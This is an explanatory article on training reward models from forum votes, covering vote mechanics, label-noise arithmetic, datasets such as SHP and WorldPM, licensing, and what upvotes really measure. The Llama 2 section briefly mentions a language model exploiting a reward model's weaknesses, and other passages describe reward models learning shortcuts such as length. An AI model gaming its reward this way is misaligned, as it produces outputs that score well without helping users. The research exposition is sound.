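# Forum votes as preference data for reward models, and the noise in them

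## How a vote becomes a training label

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores answers to questions, with higher scores for answers that people would prefer. Developers use reward models, which some researchers call preference models, to train large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The language model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Training a reward model requires many examples of what people prefer, and commissioning them is expensive. Public forums such as Reddit, Stack Exchange and Quora hold millions of answers that users have voted up or down, and several research groups have trained reward models on those votes.

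Besides quality, a vote count reflects how many readers saw the answer, what earlier voters did, and occasionally an organised campaign. Any of these influences can carry over from the count to the reward model, and then to the language model. Much of the evidence about them comes from studies of forums, which measure votes rather than reward models.

### Voting on Reddit and Stack Exchange

Reddit is divided into topical communities called subreddits, where users submit posts and comment on them. When a post asks a question, the comments directly beneath it serve as the answers. Each post and comment has an up arrow and a down arrow, and Pew Research Center defines a vote as a way for users to indicate their opinion of what they have read. A user can vote once on any post, according to *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2016). A comment's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes,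 plus one. The extra point represents an upvote from the author's own account, according to *Tracking Patterns in Toxicity and Antisocial Behavior Over User Lifetimes* (2024).

Reddit's API supplies only a comment's net score, upvotes minus downvotes. *CommunityBench* (2026) points out that a comment with 10 upvotes and 5 downvotes therefore looks the same as one with 100 and 95, although two-thirds of voters upvoted the first and only about half upvoted the second.

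Reddit's default comment order, "best", uses a formula adopted in 2009 that computes the lowest plausible true share of upvotes, at 95% confidence, given the votes so far. *ControversialQA* (2023) instead describes "best" as a ranking by score, meaning upvotes minus downvotes. Stack Overflow's *Alternate Sorting Orders* (2009) reprints the formula with Reddit's own example of two comments, one with 10 upvotes and 1 downvote and the other with 40 upvotes and 20 downvotes. The lower bound is about 0.68 for the first and 0.56 for the second, so the first appears higher on the page, although its score is only 9, against 20. A training label made from scores would therefore mark the second comment as preferred, even though Reddit places it lower.

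Stack Exchange is a network of question-and-answer sites, each devoted to one subject. The best known is Stack Overflow, for programmers. An answer's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes, with no extra point, and Stack Overflow lists the highest-scoring answers first by default. Voting rights depend on reputation, which users earn mostly from other people's upvotes. According to Stack Overflow (2025), the site historically required 15 reputation points to upvote and 125 to downvote, but now lets newcomers vote through "free votes". Downvoting also lowers the voter's own reputation, a penalty Reddit does not impose. Stack Overflow concluded in 2009 that downvotes were probably much rarer on its site than on Reddit, so a score near zero may not mean the same thing on both.

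Unlike Reddit, Stack Exchange also lets the person who asked a question mark one answer as accepted, which puts a coloured tick beside it. According to Stack Overflow's *What does it mean when an answer is "accepted"?*, the tick means only that the answer worked for that person, who may never come back to move it when a better answer arrives. Acceptance does not change the score directly, but it can affect which answers readers see. Until September 2021, Stack Overflow pinned the accepted answer to the top of the page whatever its score. It then dropped the pin and let other sites in the network choose whether to do the same. Mathematics and Physics dropped it, while Super User and Code Review kept it.

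### From two scores to one label

A researcher turns such a page into training data by making preference pairs, each consisting of two answers to the same question and a record of which has the higher score. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, built pairs from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Quora. For each post, they drew two answers at random with different net votes and labelled the higher-scoring one as preferred. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset, a collection of Reddit pairs, stores the label as a 1 or a 0 and keeps the ratio of the two scores in a separate field.

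The label records only which answer has the higher score, so scores of 500 and 20 produce the same label as scores of 3 and 2. This makes the labels more robust than the votes in one respect, because voting errors reverse a label only if they outweigh the difference between the scores. A voter who clicks the down arrow instead of the up arrow leaves the score two points lower than intended. If two answers have scores of 120 and 100, it takes eleven such mistakes on the leading answer to reverse the label, but one is enough if the scores are 3 and 2.

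Chance errors also partly cancel, so heavy voting protects a label against careless votes, but not against votes that lean towards one answer for reasons unrelated to its quality. Suppose 100 careless votes land on the two answers, each as likely to help one as the other. Their combined effect is typically about ten points, the square root of 100. They would reverse a true margin of 20 points less than 2% of the time, but a margin of 2 points about 38% of the time. If instead 60 of the 100 votes favour the weaker answer because of a lean, they cut its deficit by 20 points. Doubling the number of votes at the same lean doubles that shift, but increases the chance error only by a factor of about 1.4.

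### What the reward model learns from the labels

Learning a reward from human comparisons predates chatbots. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) had people compare short segments of an agent's behaviour and trained the agent to produce behaviour they preferred. For language models, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, named two uses for a trained preference model. It can filter outputs, or it can supply the reward in reinforcement learning, which trains the language model to produce outputs that earn higher rewards. A simple kind of filtering is best-of-N sampling, in which the language model writes N candidate answers and the system outputs the one with the highest reward.

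A reward model is usually itself a language model. Wang and colleagues describe the standard construction, which replaces the last layer with one that outputs a single number. The link between those numbers and the labels is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two answers, then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)).

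The sigmoid function σ turns the difference between two rewards into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give 0.5. A difference of 1 gives about 0.73, 2 gives about 0.88, and 3 gives about 0.95. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change the probability, which is one reason *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls a reward model a proxy and "not an absolute measurement device".

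Training adjusts the model to make the observed labels as probable as possible. For each pair it minimises the loss

L = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)),

averaged over the dataset, which amounts to logistic regression on reward differences. Suppose the model currently puts A ahead of B by 1. If the label agrees, the loss is 0.31; if the label favours B, the loss is 1.31. The pull on the reward difference is proportional to the probability that the model had given to the opposite outcome, so the contrary label pulls with a force of 0.73 and the agreeing label with a force of 0.27. A single wrong label moves this model almost three times as far as a single right one.

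The two pulls balance when the share of labels favouring A equals the probability the model gives A. If 73% of the labels on similar pairs favour answers like A, the model settles on a score difference of 1. A label doesn't record how many votes separated the two answers, so the model can learn the size of a gap only from how consistently similar pairs come out.

### What random flips do

Let p be the probability that a correctly recorded label favours A, and suppose that chance then flips each label with probability e. A label in favour of A can now arise in two ways. Either it favoured A and chance left it alone, with probability p(1 − e), or it favoured B and chance flipped it, with probability (1 − p)e. The observed preference is the sum:

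p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = p + e(1 − 2p).

With a true preference p = 0.9 and a flip rate e = 0.1, this gives an observed preference of 0.82. Subtracting 0.5 from both sides shows that the observed preference is (1 − 2e) times as far from 0.5 as the true one, so here the distance shrinks from 0.4 to 0.32. As long as e is below 0.5, this factor is positive, so random flips reduce the reward difference between two answers but never change which one is preferred.

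*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) adapts a method that trains the language model directly on preference pairs, with no separate reward model, to handle labels flipped at random with probability e. It proves a bound on the remaining error that grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2e) and falls with the square root of the number of pairs. Matching the bound for labels with no flips therefore takes 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many pairs. The table works this out for a true preference of 0.9.

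| Flip rate e | Observed preference | Reward difference learned | Pairs needed, relative to clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 2.20 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 1.52 | 1.6 |
| 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 4 |
| 0.4 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | no number suffices |

*B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, adds this kind of noise by flipping its simulated teachers' choices with probability e. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) assumes that a person answers at random with probability q, which is equivalent to e = q/2 because half of random answers are right by chance. It reports that the 2017 work on human comparisons set q to 0.1, a flip rate of 5%, without explaining the choice.

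A constant flip rate doesn't describe vote data well, though, because narrow margins are much easier to overturn. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) uses a closer model, in which simulated annotators choose correctly with probability σ(βΔ), where Δ is the true difference in reward and β is how careful the annotators are. At the default β of 1, they mislabel 27% of pairs whose rewards differ by 1 but only 5% of pairs whose rewards differ by 3. These errors are milder than the same number spread evenly across pairs, because they are concentrated where the two answers are nearly equal in quality.

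In two experiments, researchers added noise to the labels used to train reward models. The results broadly agree with the arithmetic, though neither experiment used forum votes. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) drew 300,000 labels from the Bradley-Terry formula, and 33.6% of them differed from the noiseless labels. The scaling trend that its theory predicts still held, with a slightly looser fit, and the paper suggests that more samples would let the noise average out. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) corrupted labels in HelpSteer2, a dataset of ratings by trained annotators. With a quarter of the labels corrupted at random, the reward model scored 0.804 on RewardBench, a standard test of picking the better answer, which was close to its result without noise. With every label corrupted, it scored 0.532, about chance. The corruption evidently replaced labels with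 random ones, since flipping every label would have taught the model the preferences backwards. Random replacement does less damage than flipping the same share of labels. Performance held up well on safety questions but fell more on reasoning and the harder chat questions.

### Where systematic bias differs

The reassuring result depends on label flips being unrelated to what the answers contain. Errors that only favour whichever answer is in the first slot of the training pair are harmless, because shuffling the slots removes the bias. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves that such asymmetric noise reduces to symmetric noise. The Stanford dataset already randomises which comment comes first, but shuffling does not remove errors that depend on the answers themselves.

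Suppose the better answer in every pair should win 90% of the time, and 12% of all labels are flipped. If the flips are random, the better answer wins about 80% of the time in every pair. If the flips all fall on the fifth of pairs in which the worse answer was posted first, 60% of the labels in that fifth are flipped. The better answer then wins only 42% of the time in those pairs, while still winning 90% of the time in the rest. The overall error rate is the same in both cases, so the error rate alone is a poor guide to how much harm a dataset will do.

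The effect on the reward model depends on whether early and late answers differ in their text, because the model's input is the question and the answers, usually without posting times or page positions. If the texts don't differ, the model cannot distinguish the affected pairs, and the effect is the same as a 12% flip rate spread evenly across all pairs. But if early answers tend to be short, for example, the model can learn to reward shortness, and training on more data then reinforces that error.

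### Kinds of distortion in votes

Random error, such as when a reader scrolling on a phone accidentally taps the wrong arrow, is the mildest distortion. A single mistake may decide a close pair, but over many pairs these mistakes don't favour any particular sort of answer.

Systematic bias pushes labels in the same direction whenever some feature other than quality is present. For example, according to the Stanford dataset's documentation, a comment posted in the first minutes tends to get a higher score simply because more people see it.

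People who deliberately manipulate votes choose their targets, as when members of one subreddit agree to downvote a user in another. The label flips they cause are therefore not random, and they can change tactics when a forum detects them. Partly for this reason, Reddit alters the vote counts it displays so that someone running a voting bot cannot easily tell whether the bot's votes still count. *What Makes Programmers Laugh?* (2024) mentions this feature, which is called score fuzzing.

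Some honest, deliberate votes express something other than quality. In *Reasons for voting on questions and answers*, the programmer Jon Skeet (2009) described "sympathy" upvotes on Stack Overflow, which come from readers who find an answer mediocre but think it did not deserve its negative score. On its help page about voting, Stack Overflow says that an upvote marks a post as useful and well-researched, and also recommends upvotes as a way to thank the author. Checks for accidental or fraudulent votes would not remove sympathetic or grateful ones, so they count as much toward the score as votes from people who tested the answer and found that it worked.

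## Datasets and reward models built on forum votes

### Preference pre-training at Anthropic

An early large-scale use of forum votes came from Askell and colleagues at Anthropic in 2021. They wanted reward models that could learn from a few thousand human comparisons, so they added a stage called preference model pre-training between ordinary language-model training and the final training on human comparisons. In this stage, the model learned to predict which of two public texts people had favoured. They tried it on models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters.

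Most of the data came from Stack Exchange. Each answer received a value

s = log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number, plus 1 if the asker had accepted the answer,

except that answers with negative votes received −1. For each question, the researchers drew two answers with different values of s and skipped the question if it had no such pair. That left 5.8 million training pairs.

The logarithm makes s depend on ratios of upvotes rather than differences. Answers with 100 and 120 upvotes both score 7, so they cannot form a pair, while answers with 1 and 2 upvotes score 1 and 2 and can. The formula therefore discards the first pair, whose label ten misclicks would not change, and keeps the second, whose label a single misclick could reverse. However, a 20% lead on a busy page may have little to do with quality. Acceptance counts for about as much as doubling the upvotes, so an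 accepted answer with 3 upvotes beats an unaccepted one with 4.

Another 1.1 million pairs came from Pushshift, an archive of Reddit posts and comments. Each pair consisted of two chains of comments that differed only in the last comment. The researchers used only subreddits they considered high-quality, such as askscience, AskHistorians and changemyview, and removed comments written by bots, but this did not remove votes cast by bots. Each comment kept its author's alias in the training text, so a model could in principle have learned to favour popular authors.

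A third source, Wikipedia, supplied 1.4 million pairs that did not involve votes. Each pair showed a passage before and after an editor undid suspected vandalism. Stack Exchange made up about 70% of the combined data.

Askell and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on small datasets that had little in common with a forum, covering the quality of summaries, the most sensible continuation of a passage, and several kinds of ethical judgement. With 500 fine-tuning pairs, pre-training on the combined data clearly raised accuracy for models above about a billion parameters, but did not appear to help smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, the gain for large models was smaller.

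The gain depended on combining the preference loss with training the model to imitate the better text in each pair. When the pre-training stage used only the preference loss, the models eventually did worse than models that had skipped the stage. Imitation alone had almost no effect. The researchers suspect that the preference loss alone leads a model to trivial features such as length and word frequency. A systematic bias in votes can reach a reward model through features like these.

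The format of the labels also affected accuracy. Askell and colleagues replaced each ranked pair with two judgements. If A ranked above B, the model was trained to score A tagged "good" above A tagged "bad", and B tagged "bad" above B tagged "good". It never compared A with B directly. On average, accuracy was 5% higher than with ranked pairs after 500 fine-tuning pairs, and 2% higher after 5,000.

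This surprised some of the researchers, since a ranking contains more information than a good/bad label. They think ranked pairs teach a model to place every text on one detailed scale, which fine-tuning on a different task must then "unscramble". They tested the idea on 676 two-letter symbols in a random order. They first trained a model on a copy of that order altered by 10, 40, 160 or 640 random swaps, then trained it on the original. More swaps slowed the later learning, and past some point the earlier training was worse than none. A model that had first learned only which symbols belonged in the top half did about as well as one first trained on a moderately altered order. The experiment used no forum data, but it suggests that coarse labels are safer when a forum's ranking differs a lot from the one a developer wants.

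In another variant, the researchers kept the better Reddit comment from each pair and replaced the worse one with text from a language model. Fine-tuned accuracy rose on the continuation task and somewhat on summaries, both of which include machine-written text, while the ethics results were mixed. The votes matter less in these pairs, because even if they favored the worse of two human comments, that comment may still be better than the model's text. This assumption was reasonable for the model used, which had 2.7 billion parameters, but it is much weaker for current models.

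### The Stanford Human Preferences dataset

Anthropic did not publish its Reddit pairs. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) is a public alternative with 385,563 pairs from 18 subreddits. The most pairs came from askengineers (62,888) and the fewest from asksocialscience (3,041). Stanford chose subreddits with at least 100,000 subscribers where posts ask for something, users value helpful replies, and replies have some objective basis, as in askscience but not AskAmericans.

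Reddit makes it hard to retrieve more than the top 1,000 posts in a subreddit. SHP started from those and used Reddit's search function to find 25 similar posts for each, which gave up to 7,500 posts per subreddit. It kept unedited text posts from before 2023 that had a score of at least 10 and were not marked as adult content. Each comment needed a score of at least 2 and could not come from a moderator, a deleted account or the post's author. SHP also applied a rule about posting times, meant to offset the greater exposure of early comments.

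The minimum score excludes most abuse and spam, but also every answer with a negative score. A reward model trained on SHP therefore learns to distinguish liked answers from better-liked ones.

The pairs also overlap. The creators collected up to 50 comments per post, which can form as many as 1,225 pairs, with each comment appearing in up to 49 of them. Stanford warns that this makes it easy for a model to overfit by memorising particular comments instead of learning what makes answers better. The 385,563 labels also contain less independent evidence than the same number of separate comparisons, because one comment with an undeservedly high score can make dozens of labels wrong, all in its favour.

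Stanford reports that FLAN-T5-xl, a language model with 3 billion parameters, correctly predicts 72–73% of the held-out labels after training on SHP. Its accuracy on individual subreddits ranges from 65% to 80%. Stanford also released two SteamSHP reward models, trained on SHP and Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons. The model with 3 billion parameters scores 72.8%, and the one with 780 million scores 72.0%.

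The test labels are also votes, so these figures measure agreement with Reddit users. Learning the voters' biases would raise a model's score, and judging quality correctly would lower it wherever the votes were wrong. A good score on one subreddit also doesn't carry over to every other subreddit. Stanford expects a model trained on cooking questions to do poorly at judging answers about cars.

A successor, SHP-2, has 4.8 million pairs from 70 subreddits and 59 Stack Exchange sites, according to a documentation update by one of its creators. For Stack Exchange, the creators lowered the minimum question score to 5 and included answers with negative scores. They reasoned that on a strictly moderated site, an answer with a negative score is probably mistaken rather than abusive, and therefore a useful example for a reward model.

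### StackLLaMA and Llama 2

Developers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, built StackLLaMA from Meta's language model LLaMA, with forum votes as the only source of preferences. According to the company's guide, *Using LLaMA models with TRL*, they first trained LLaMA on Stack Exchange text. They then trained a reward model on 100,000 pairs of answers labelled by score, with 50,000 more held out for testing. Finally, they used the reward model in reinforcement learning. Beeching, Belkada and colleagues released the result as *Llama-se-rl-peft*. Because the reward model was trained without any commissioned comparisons, nothing in its training could offset a bias in the votes.

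Meta itself combined forum votes with other preference data. *Llama 2* (2023), its report on the next generation of the model, lists 1,038,480 comparisons from Stack Exchange and 74,882 from SHP. Together they make up 38% of the 2.9 million comparisons listed, and about three-quarters of those from outside Meta. Their weight in training was smaller. Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. The helpfulness model's training mixture gave Meta's own helpfulness comparisons as much weight as all other sources combined, and the safety model's mixture was 90% safety data.

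Meta used the public datasets to start training its reward models while it collected its own comparisons. It kept them because they did no visible harm, and because more varied data might make it harder for the language model to exploit the reward model's weaknesses. This is evidence that forum votes are tolerable in a mixture, but the report does not isolate the effect of the forum pairs, so whether they improve it is unknown.

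*Llama 2* does, however, test a reward model that depends heavily on votes. Meta ran the larger SteamSHP model on several sets of comparisons, where guessing would score 50%. It scored 75.7% on SHP but only 52.8% on Meta's helpfulness comparisons, which were hard for every model. Even Meta's own helpfulness model scored 63.2% on them. On Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, SteamSHP scored 34.2%, well below chance. Stanford does not recommend SHP for reducing harm, since its labels concern helpfulness, and a model that rewards helpfulness can give a higher score to the answer that complies with a dangerous request.

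SHP also remained in use in mixtures of public data. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) included 93,301 SHP pairs, in which the preferred comment averaged 174 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the rejected one 89. With a gap that large, a reward model can get many labels right by favoring the longer comment, though longer comments may well be more helpful.

### WorldPM

The main attraction of votes is their number. Wang and colleagues, most of them at Alibaba's Qwen team, obtained 15 million pairs from Stack Exchange votes for WorldPM, the largest published experiment of this kind described here. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a team of fewer than 20 trained annotators labelled 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week, at an estimated 10 to 70 cents each. At those rates, labelling 15 million pairs would take about a century and cost $1.5 million to $10.5 million.

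They chose Stack Exchange after smaller trials that also included Reddit and Quora. An accepted answer received one extra upvote, a much smaller bonus than in Anthropic's formula. That vote can break or create a tie, but it cannot reverse a label. Much of the site was unusable because most questions had only one answer and many answers had no votes.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 72 billion parameters, using each pair only once. They measured the Bradley-Terry loss on 12 test sets whose labels did not come from forum votes. If the loss fell during training, the model had learned something from the votes that applied elsewhere. The results depended on the kind of test.

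The loss fell steadily for all three models on tests with deliberately flawed answers, some containing factual errors and others well written but incomplete or off topic. The decline followed a power law, in which each doubling of the data reduces the loss by roughly the same percentage.

Only the 72-billion-parameter model improved on all six tests with checkable answers, such as programming and mathematics problems. The 7-billion model improved slightly on two, which covered basic programming and instruction following, but got worse on harder tests. The 1.5-billion model improved on none.

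Training on more votes did not improve results on tests of subjective preference at any model size. These tests used judgements by GPT-4, ratings by the trained annotators of HelpSteer2, and choices by visitors to Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. The losses soon levelled off or rose, and the 72-billion-parameter model did no better than the 7-billion-parameter one.

Wang and colleagues attribute part of this to length. On Stack Exchange, longer answers tend to get somewhat more votes, and early in training the models relied on length more than the labels justified. They were right on 82% of pairs when the preferred answer was longer, but only 57% when it was shorter. With more training, accuracy stayed about the same on the first group and kept rising on the second. Chatbot Arena's visitors and GPT-4 still tended to reward length and formatting, so a model that no longer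 did so scored lower on tests based on their judgments.

Length cannot be the whole explanation. When the researchers adjusted the scores for length and formatting, the 72-billion-parameter model overtook the 7-billion-parameter one on the human judgements, but more training data still did not lower the loss. The adjustment hardly changed the results on HelpSteer2, which had shown no improvement with scale before it.

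The fading of the length bias is still encouraging for vote data. A reward model can unlearn a shortcut if enough pairs contradict it, and Stack Exchange contains many short answers that won. Training would not correct a bias this way if the data contained few exceptions to it.

The 72-billion-parameter model's training loss also dropped abruptly after about 12.6 million pairs. Wang and colleagues interpret the drop as a shift to a more general representation of preferences, but a single run is weak evidence for this.

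#### Gains after fine-tuning

WorldPM is meant mainly as a starting point for further training. The WorldPM paper compares Qwen2.5 models fine-tuned on three other preference datasets, with and without first training on the 15 million forum pairs. The table gives the percentage of test pairs that the 72-billion-parameter model judged correctly, first without WorldPM and then with it, adjusted for length and formatting.

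| Test | HelpSteer2 (7,000 pairs) | UltraFeedback (100,000 pairs) | RLHFlow (800,000 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming (PPE-MBPP) | 70.5 → 78.8 | 75.0 → 79.5 | 82.3 → 82.4 |
| Mathematics (RM-Bench) | 72.8 → 77.7 | 73.7 → 77.8 | 87.8 → 86.2 |
| Misleading answers (OffsetBias) | 83.1 → 89.8 | 87.3 → 88.1 | 87.9 → 87.5 |
| Chatbot Arena choices (PPE-Human) | 64.8 → 66.7 | 65.1 → 66.9 | 68.1 → 68.9 |
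| Harmlessness (RMB) | 69.4 → 70.3 | 69.6 → 68.4 | 60.5 → 60.0 |

The forum pairs helped most when the fine-tuning set was small, as in Anthropic's experiments. With 800,000 fine-tuning pairs, they added little and lowered scores on some tests by a point or more. Safety results were mixed throughout. Wang and colleagues report relative improvements, so the 8.3-point gain on programming appears in their results as 11.7%.

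They also trained two 72-billion-parameter reward models on Alibaba's own preference data, one of them starting from WorldPM, and used each in reinforcement learning on QwQ-32B, a Qwen reasoning model. On Alibaba's internal tests, starting from WorldPM raised the language model's score from 56.6 to 64.5 on code, from 61.2 to 66.2 on following instructions and from 73.5 to 78.1 on creative writing. These three gains match the "4% to 8%" in the paper's abstract. Scores rose by only 2.3 points on mathematics and 1.1 on open-ended questions. On public benchmarks, Arena Hard rose from 91.1 to 93.1, while Alpaca Eval and MT-Bench barely changed.

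This is unusually direct evidence that forum votes can improve a language model, since both reward models were trained on the same in-house data. It does not fully separate the effect of the votes from that of the text, because the WorldPM version was also trained on millions of extra questions and answers. Anthropic's finding that imitation alone hardly helped suggests that the text was not the main cause.

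The gains were largest in mathematics and programming, where developers need votes least. Wang and colleagues point out that automatic checks can now supply rewards for much of this work, but that reward models remain indispensable for subjective questions. For those questions, they expect better annotation to help more than additional forum data.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that adding 12 million unchecked pairs to a small, carefully labelled set produced almost no improvement, which is another reason to doubt that quantity is enough. A model with 8 billion parameters trained on 290,000 curated pairs outperformed the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion. The study did not test forum votes in particular, and it mixed the unchecked pairs with the good ones, whereas WorldPM trained on the votes first and then used cleaner data to correct the result.

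### Vote data in 2026

Researchers still use forum votes in 2026, often through SHP and mostly for methods papers or specialised systems. *Pref-CTRL* (2026), which steers a language model by editing its internal representations, uses SHP and three datasets that do not come from forums. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) uses SHP's pairs on academia, baking, engineering and philosophy.

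*LLUMI* (2026) uses votes to train a model that helps people write supportive replies to Reddit posts about mental health. The researchers first trained a language model to imitate 42,503 comments with scores of at least 2, taking at most three per post. They then trained it directly on preference pairs, a method called direct preference optimization. Some pairs compared a higher-scoring comment with a lower-scoring one. Others compared one of the two best human comments with a reply from the researchers' own model and always marked the human comment as preferred, much like Anthropic's variant with machine-written text. A last round of training used human evaluations, so the model did not learn what counts as support from votes alone.

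Researchers also use votes to test models. *VASTU* (2026) tests whether language models can predict which comments reach the top 5% by upvotes in 15 Reddit communities. It compares models trained on one community with models trained on all of them, and concludes that language models struggle to recognise what a community values.

Other recent reward models rely on labels that someone has checked. *RightDiff* (November 2026) pools about 109,000 pairs from four public sources. In one of these, HelpSteer3, professional annotators write down their reasons. Another consists of programs that its creators deliberately put bugs into, so the correct label is known from the start. A third combines rule-based filtering with human verification.

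### Access to the data

Researchers built the early datasets when forum data was easier to obtain. Anthropic downloaded public archives of Stack Exchange and Reddit. SHP's creators scraped Reddit under the terms for its API, the interface through which programs request data, without a separate agreement with the company. Under those terms, users kept ownership of their posts and developers had a licence to copy and display them.

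By July 2023, Reddit's terms gave no right to train machine-learning models on users' posts without the rightsholders' express permission. SHP-2's creators relied on an earlier version of the terms, and noted that whether such training is legal depends on the country. In 2023, Reddit began charging for heavy use of its API and ended Pushshift's general access. In 2024, it licensed its content to Google and OpenAI.

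Stack Exchange publishes its users' answers under a Creative Commons licence that permits reuse, including commercial reuse, as long as the author is credited and the same licence is applied. SHP-2 stores the author's name and a link for every Stack Exchange answer, so people who use the dataset can give this credit. In 2024, the company behind the site signed agreements with Google and OpenAI. That year it also began asking people who download its data archive to confirm that they will not use it to train large language models, although the licence on the answers did not change.

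Older copies remain in circulation, which helps explain why papers from 2026 still use SHP. Its posts all date from before 2023, so few of the answers can have come from ChatGPT, which was released at the end of November 2022. A newer collection would need a way to tell which answers people wrote themselves.

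## What an upvote expresses: quality, agreement or taste

The case for training on votes assumes that more voters liked the answers with higher scores, that voters like an answer because they find it helpful, and that a language model should write what these voters find helpful. All three assumptions are true often enough for reward models like WorldPM to learn something useful from votes, but each fails in ways that affect the training labels.

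### Scores and approval

Scores subtract downvotes from upvotes, so a higher score doesn't always mean that more voters liked an answer. An answer with 60 upvotes and 30 downvotes scores lower than one with 35 upvotes and none, although more voters liked the first.

Age is a less obvious source of noise, because a score still counts upvotes cast when the answer was correct. Suppose a Stack Overflow answer from 2012 has 400 upvotes and recommends a function the language has since dropped, while an answer from 2022 gives the current method and has 60. The label favours the old answer, though few of the 400 people who upvoted it would recommend it today. *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow* (2019) found that users complained about such answers and that the site had no mechanism for handling them. Without posting dates, a reward model cannot learn that the old answer was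 correct when it was written.

### Approval and helpfulness

People also upvote answers that didn't help anyone. Suppose someone on Reddit asks why their sourdough collapsed. One reply explains that the dough rose for too long and scores 40. Another makes a pun about the loaf and scores 300, because most readers weren't baking bread and enjoyed the pun more. A reward model trained on this pair learns to score the pun higher.

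On a forum for jokes, the same votes would be a sensible guide. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used language models to rate jokes from r/Jokes on criteria written in plain English. The strongest predictors of upvotes were how shareable a joke was and how well it misled the listener before the reveal. Scores on either criterion placed a popular joke above an unpopular one about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

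Voters may also reward an answer because they agree with it. On r/changemyview, users post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If most readers reject the opinion, a blunt restatement of the majority view could outscore a careful reply that concedes a point. The reward model would then learn which opinions are popular there. This subreddit supplies 41,646 pairs, about 11% of Stanford's SHP dataset.

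Pressure to agree can also keep people from writing answers. For *Understanding Online Discussion Across Difference* (2024), Magu, Mathan Kumar and colleagues interviewed 20 Reddit users who discuss gun policy. Fear of downvotes made them hesitate to say anything that conflicted with a group's norms. The sample is small, the subject is unusually divisive, and the interviews did not measure votes. But where people do hold back, relabelling the pairs won't help, because the dissenting answer was never posted.

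Some forums collect judgements of quality and agreement separately. LessWrong, a discussion forum popular with AI safety researchers, lets readers cast one vote on a comment's overall value and another on whether they agree with it. A dataset built from LessWrong could take its labels from the first vote and use the second to find pairs where agreement may have determined which comment scored higher. Agreement probably still affects the overall vote, since people tend to see more merit in views they share. Reddit and Stack Exchange record only one kind of vote, so their data mixes quality with agreement.

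Phrasing also affects votes. *The Language of Approval* (Goyal, Lambert and Chandrasekharan, 2025) analysed 11 million Reddit posts from 100 subreddits, adjusting for the author's history, the time of posting and the community. Each standard deviation of clarity raised the odds of a high score by about 40%. Tentative language lowered the odds, and toxicity lowered them by only about 5%. The study covered posts, not the comments that become training answers, and its causal estimates assume that the adjustments captured every other influence. If voters treat answers the same way, a reward model will learn to favour clarity, which is desirable, but also to penalise hedging, even when the honest answer is uncertain.

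Even a sincere judgement that something is helpful can be wrong. *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (2025) compared which plans people preferred with how much the plans helped users solve maths and trivia problems. The preferences poorly predicted both users' accuracy and the time they took. The study did not use forum votes, but a forum reader who upvotes an answer without trying it has even less evidence of whether it helps.

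### Votes and correct answers

Stanford warns that the preferred answer in an SHP pair is "not necessarily the more factual one", and that most comments cite no sources. It names r/askhistorians as an exception because its strict moderators expect citations. That subreddit supplies 3,541 pairs, less than 1% of the dataset.

Code can be wrong in ways that readers don't notice. An answer that switches off a security check may make an error message disappear, so it seems to work when people try it. *The Influence of Code Comments on the Perceived Helpfulness of Stack Overflow* (2025) cites a 2018 study in which answer scores, accepted marks and user reputations misled people into using insecure code.

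One way to test votes is to compare them with the answer the asker accepted. On Stack Overflow, *Features that Predict the Acceptability of Java and JavaScript Answers* (2021) found that an answer's score did not influence whether the asker accepted it, while its author's reputation was one of the strongest predictors. In *The Myopia of Crowds*, Burghardt, Alsina and colleagues (2016) studied 250 Stack Exchange communities and found that voters were more likely to choose an answer after the asker had accepted it than before. Agreement between votes and acceptance is weak evidence that an answer is good, because many voters had already seen the asker's choice.

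According to *Gender Disparities in StackOverflow's Community-Based Question Answering* (2026), the answers to a single question are often all of high quality, so the choice between them may be subjective. People can therefore disagree about which answer is best without either side being mistaken.

Spangher and colleagues tested more directly whether correctness predicts acceptance on Mathematics Stack Exchange. They used programs to check features such as whether an answer's formulas were correct, and had a language model judge features such as whether each step followed from the last and the argument was brief and clear. The programs ranked an accepted answer above an unaccepted one at most 55% of the time, compared with 65–66% for the language model's judgements. The programs' low score doesn't show that askers accept wrong answers, because correctness cannot separate the answers if nearly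 all of them are correct, and a program can check only part of an informal proof.

Votes do reflect correctness to some extent, however. WorldPM learned from them to detect deliberately inserted factual errors, which it could not have done if they reflected only humor and shared opinions.

### Community norms

Whether voters' preferences are the right target for a model also depends on who will use it, because two communities can sincerely prefer different answers to the same question. For example, r/AskHistorians expects detailed answers with sources, while r/History has no such rule.

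In *ComPO*, Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024) measured how much these differences matter. They built ComPRed, a dataset of about 1.4 million training pairs from 187 subreddits, grouped into five themes. They trained reward models based on Llama 2 7B with and without the subreddit's name in the input. They also trained language models directly on the pairs, again with and without the name, and asked GPT-4 which of two answers would get more upvotes in the subreddit.

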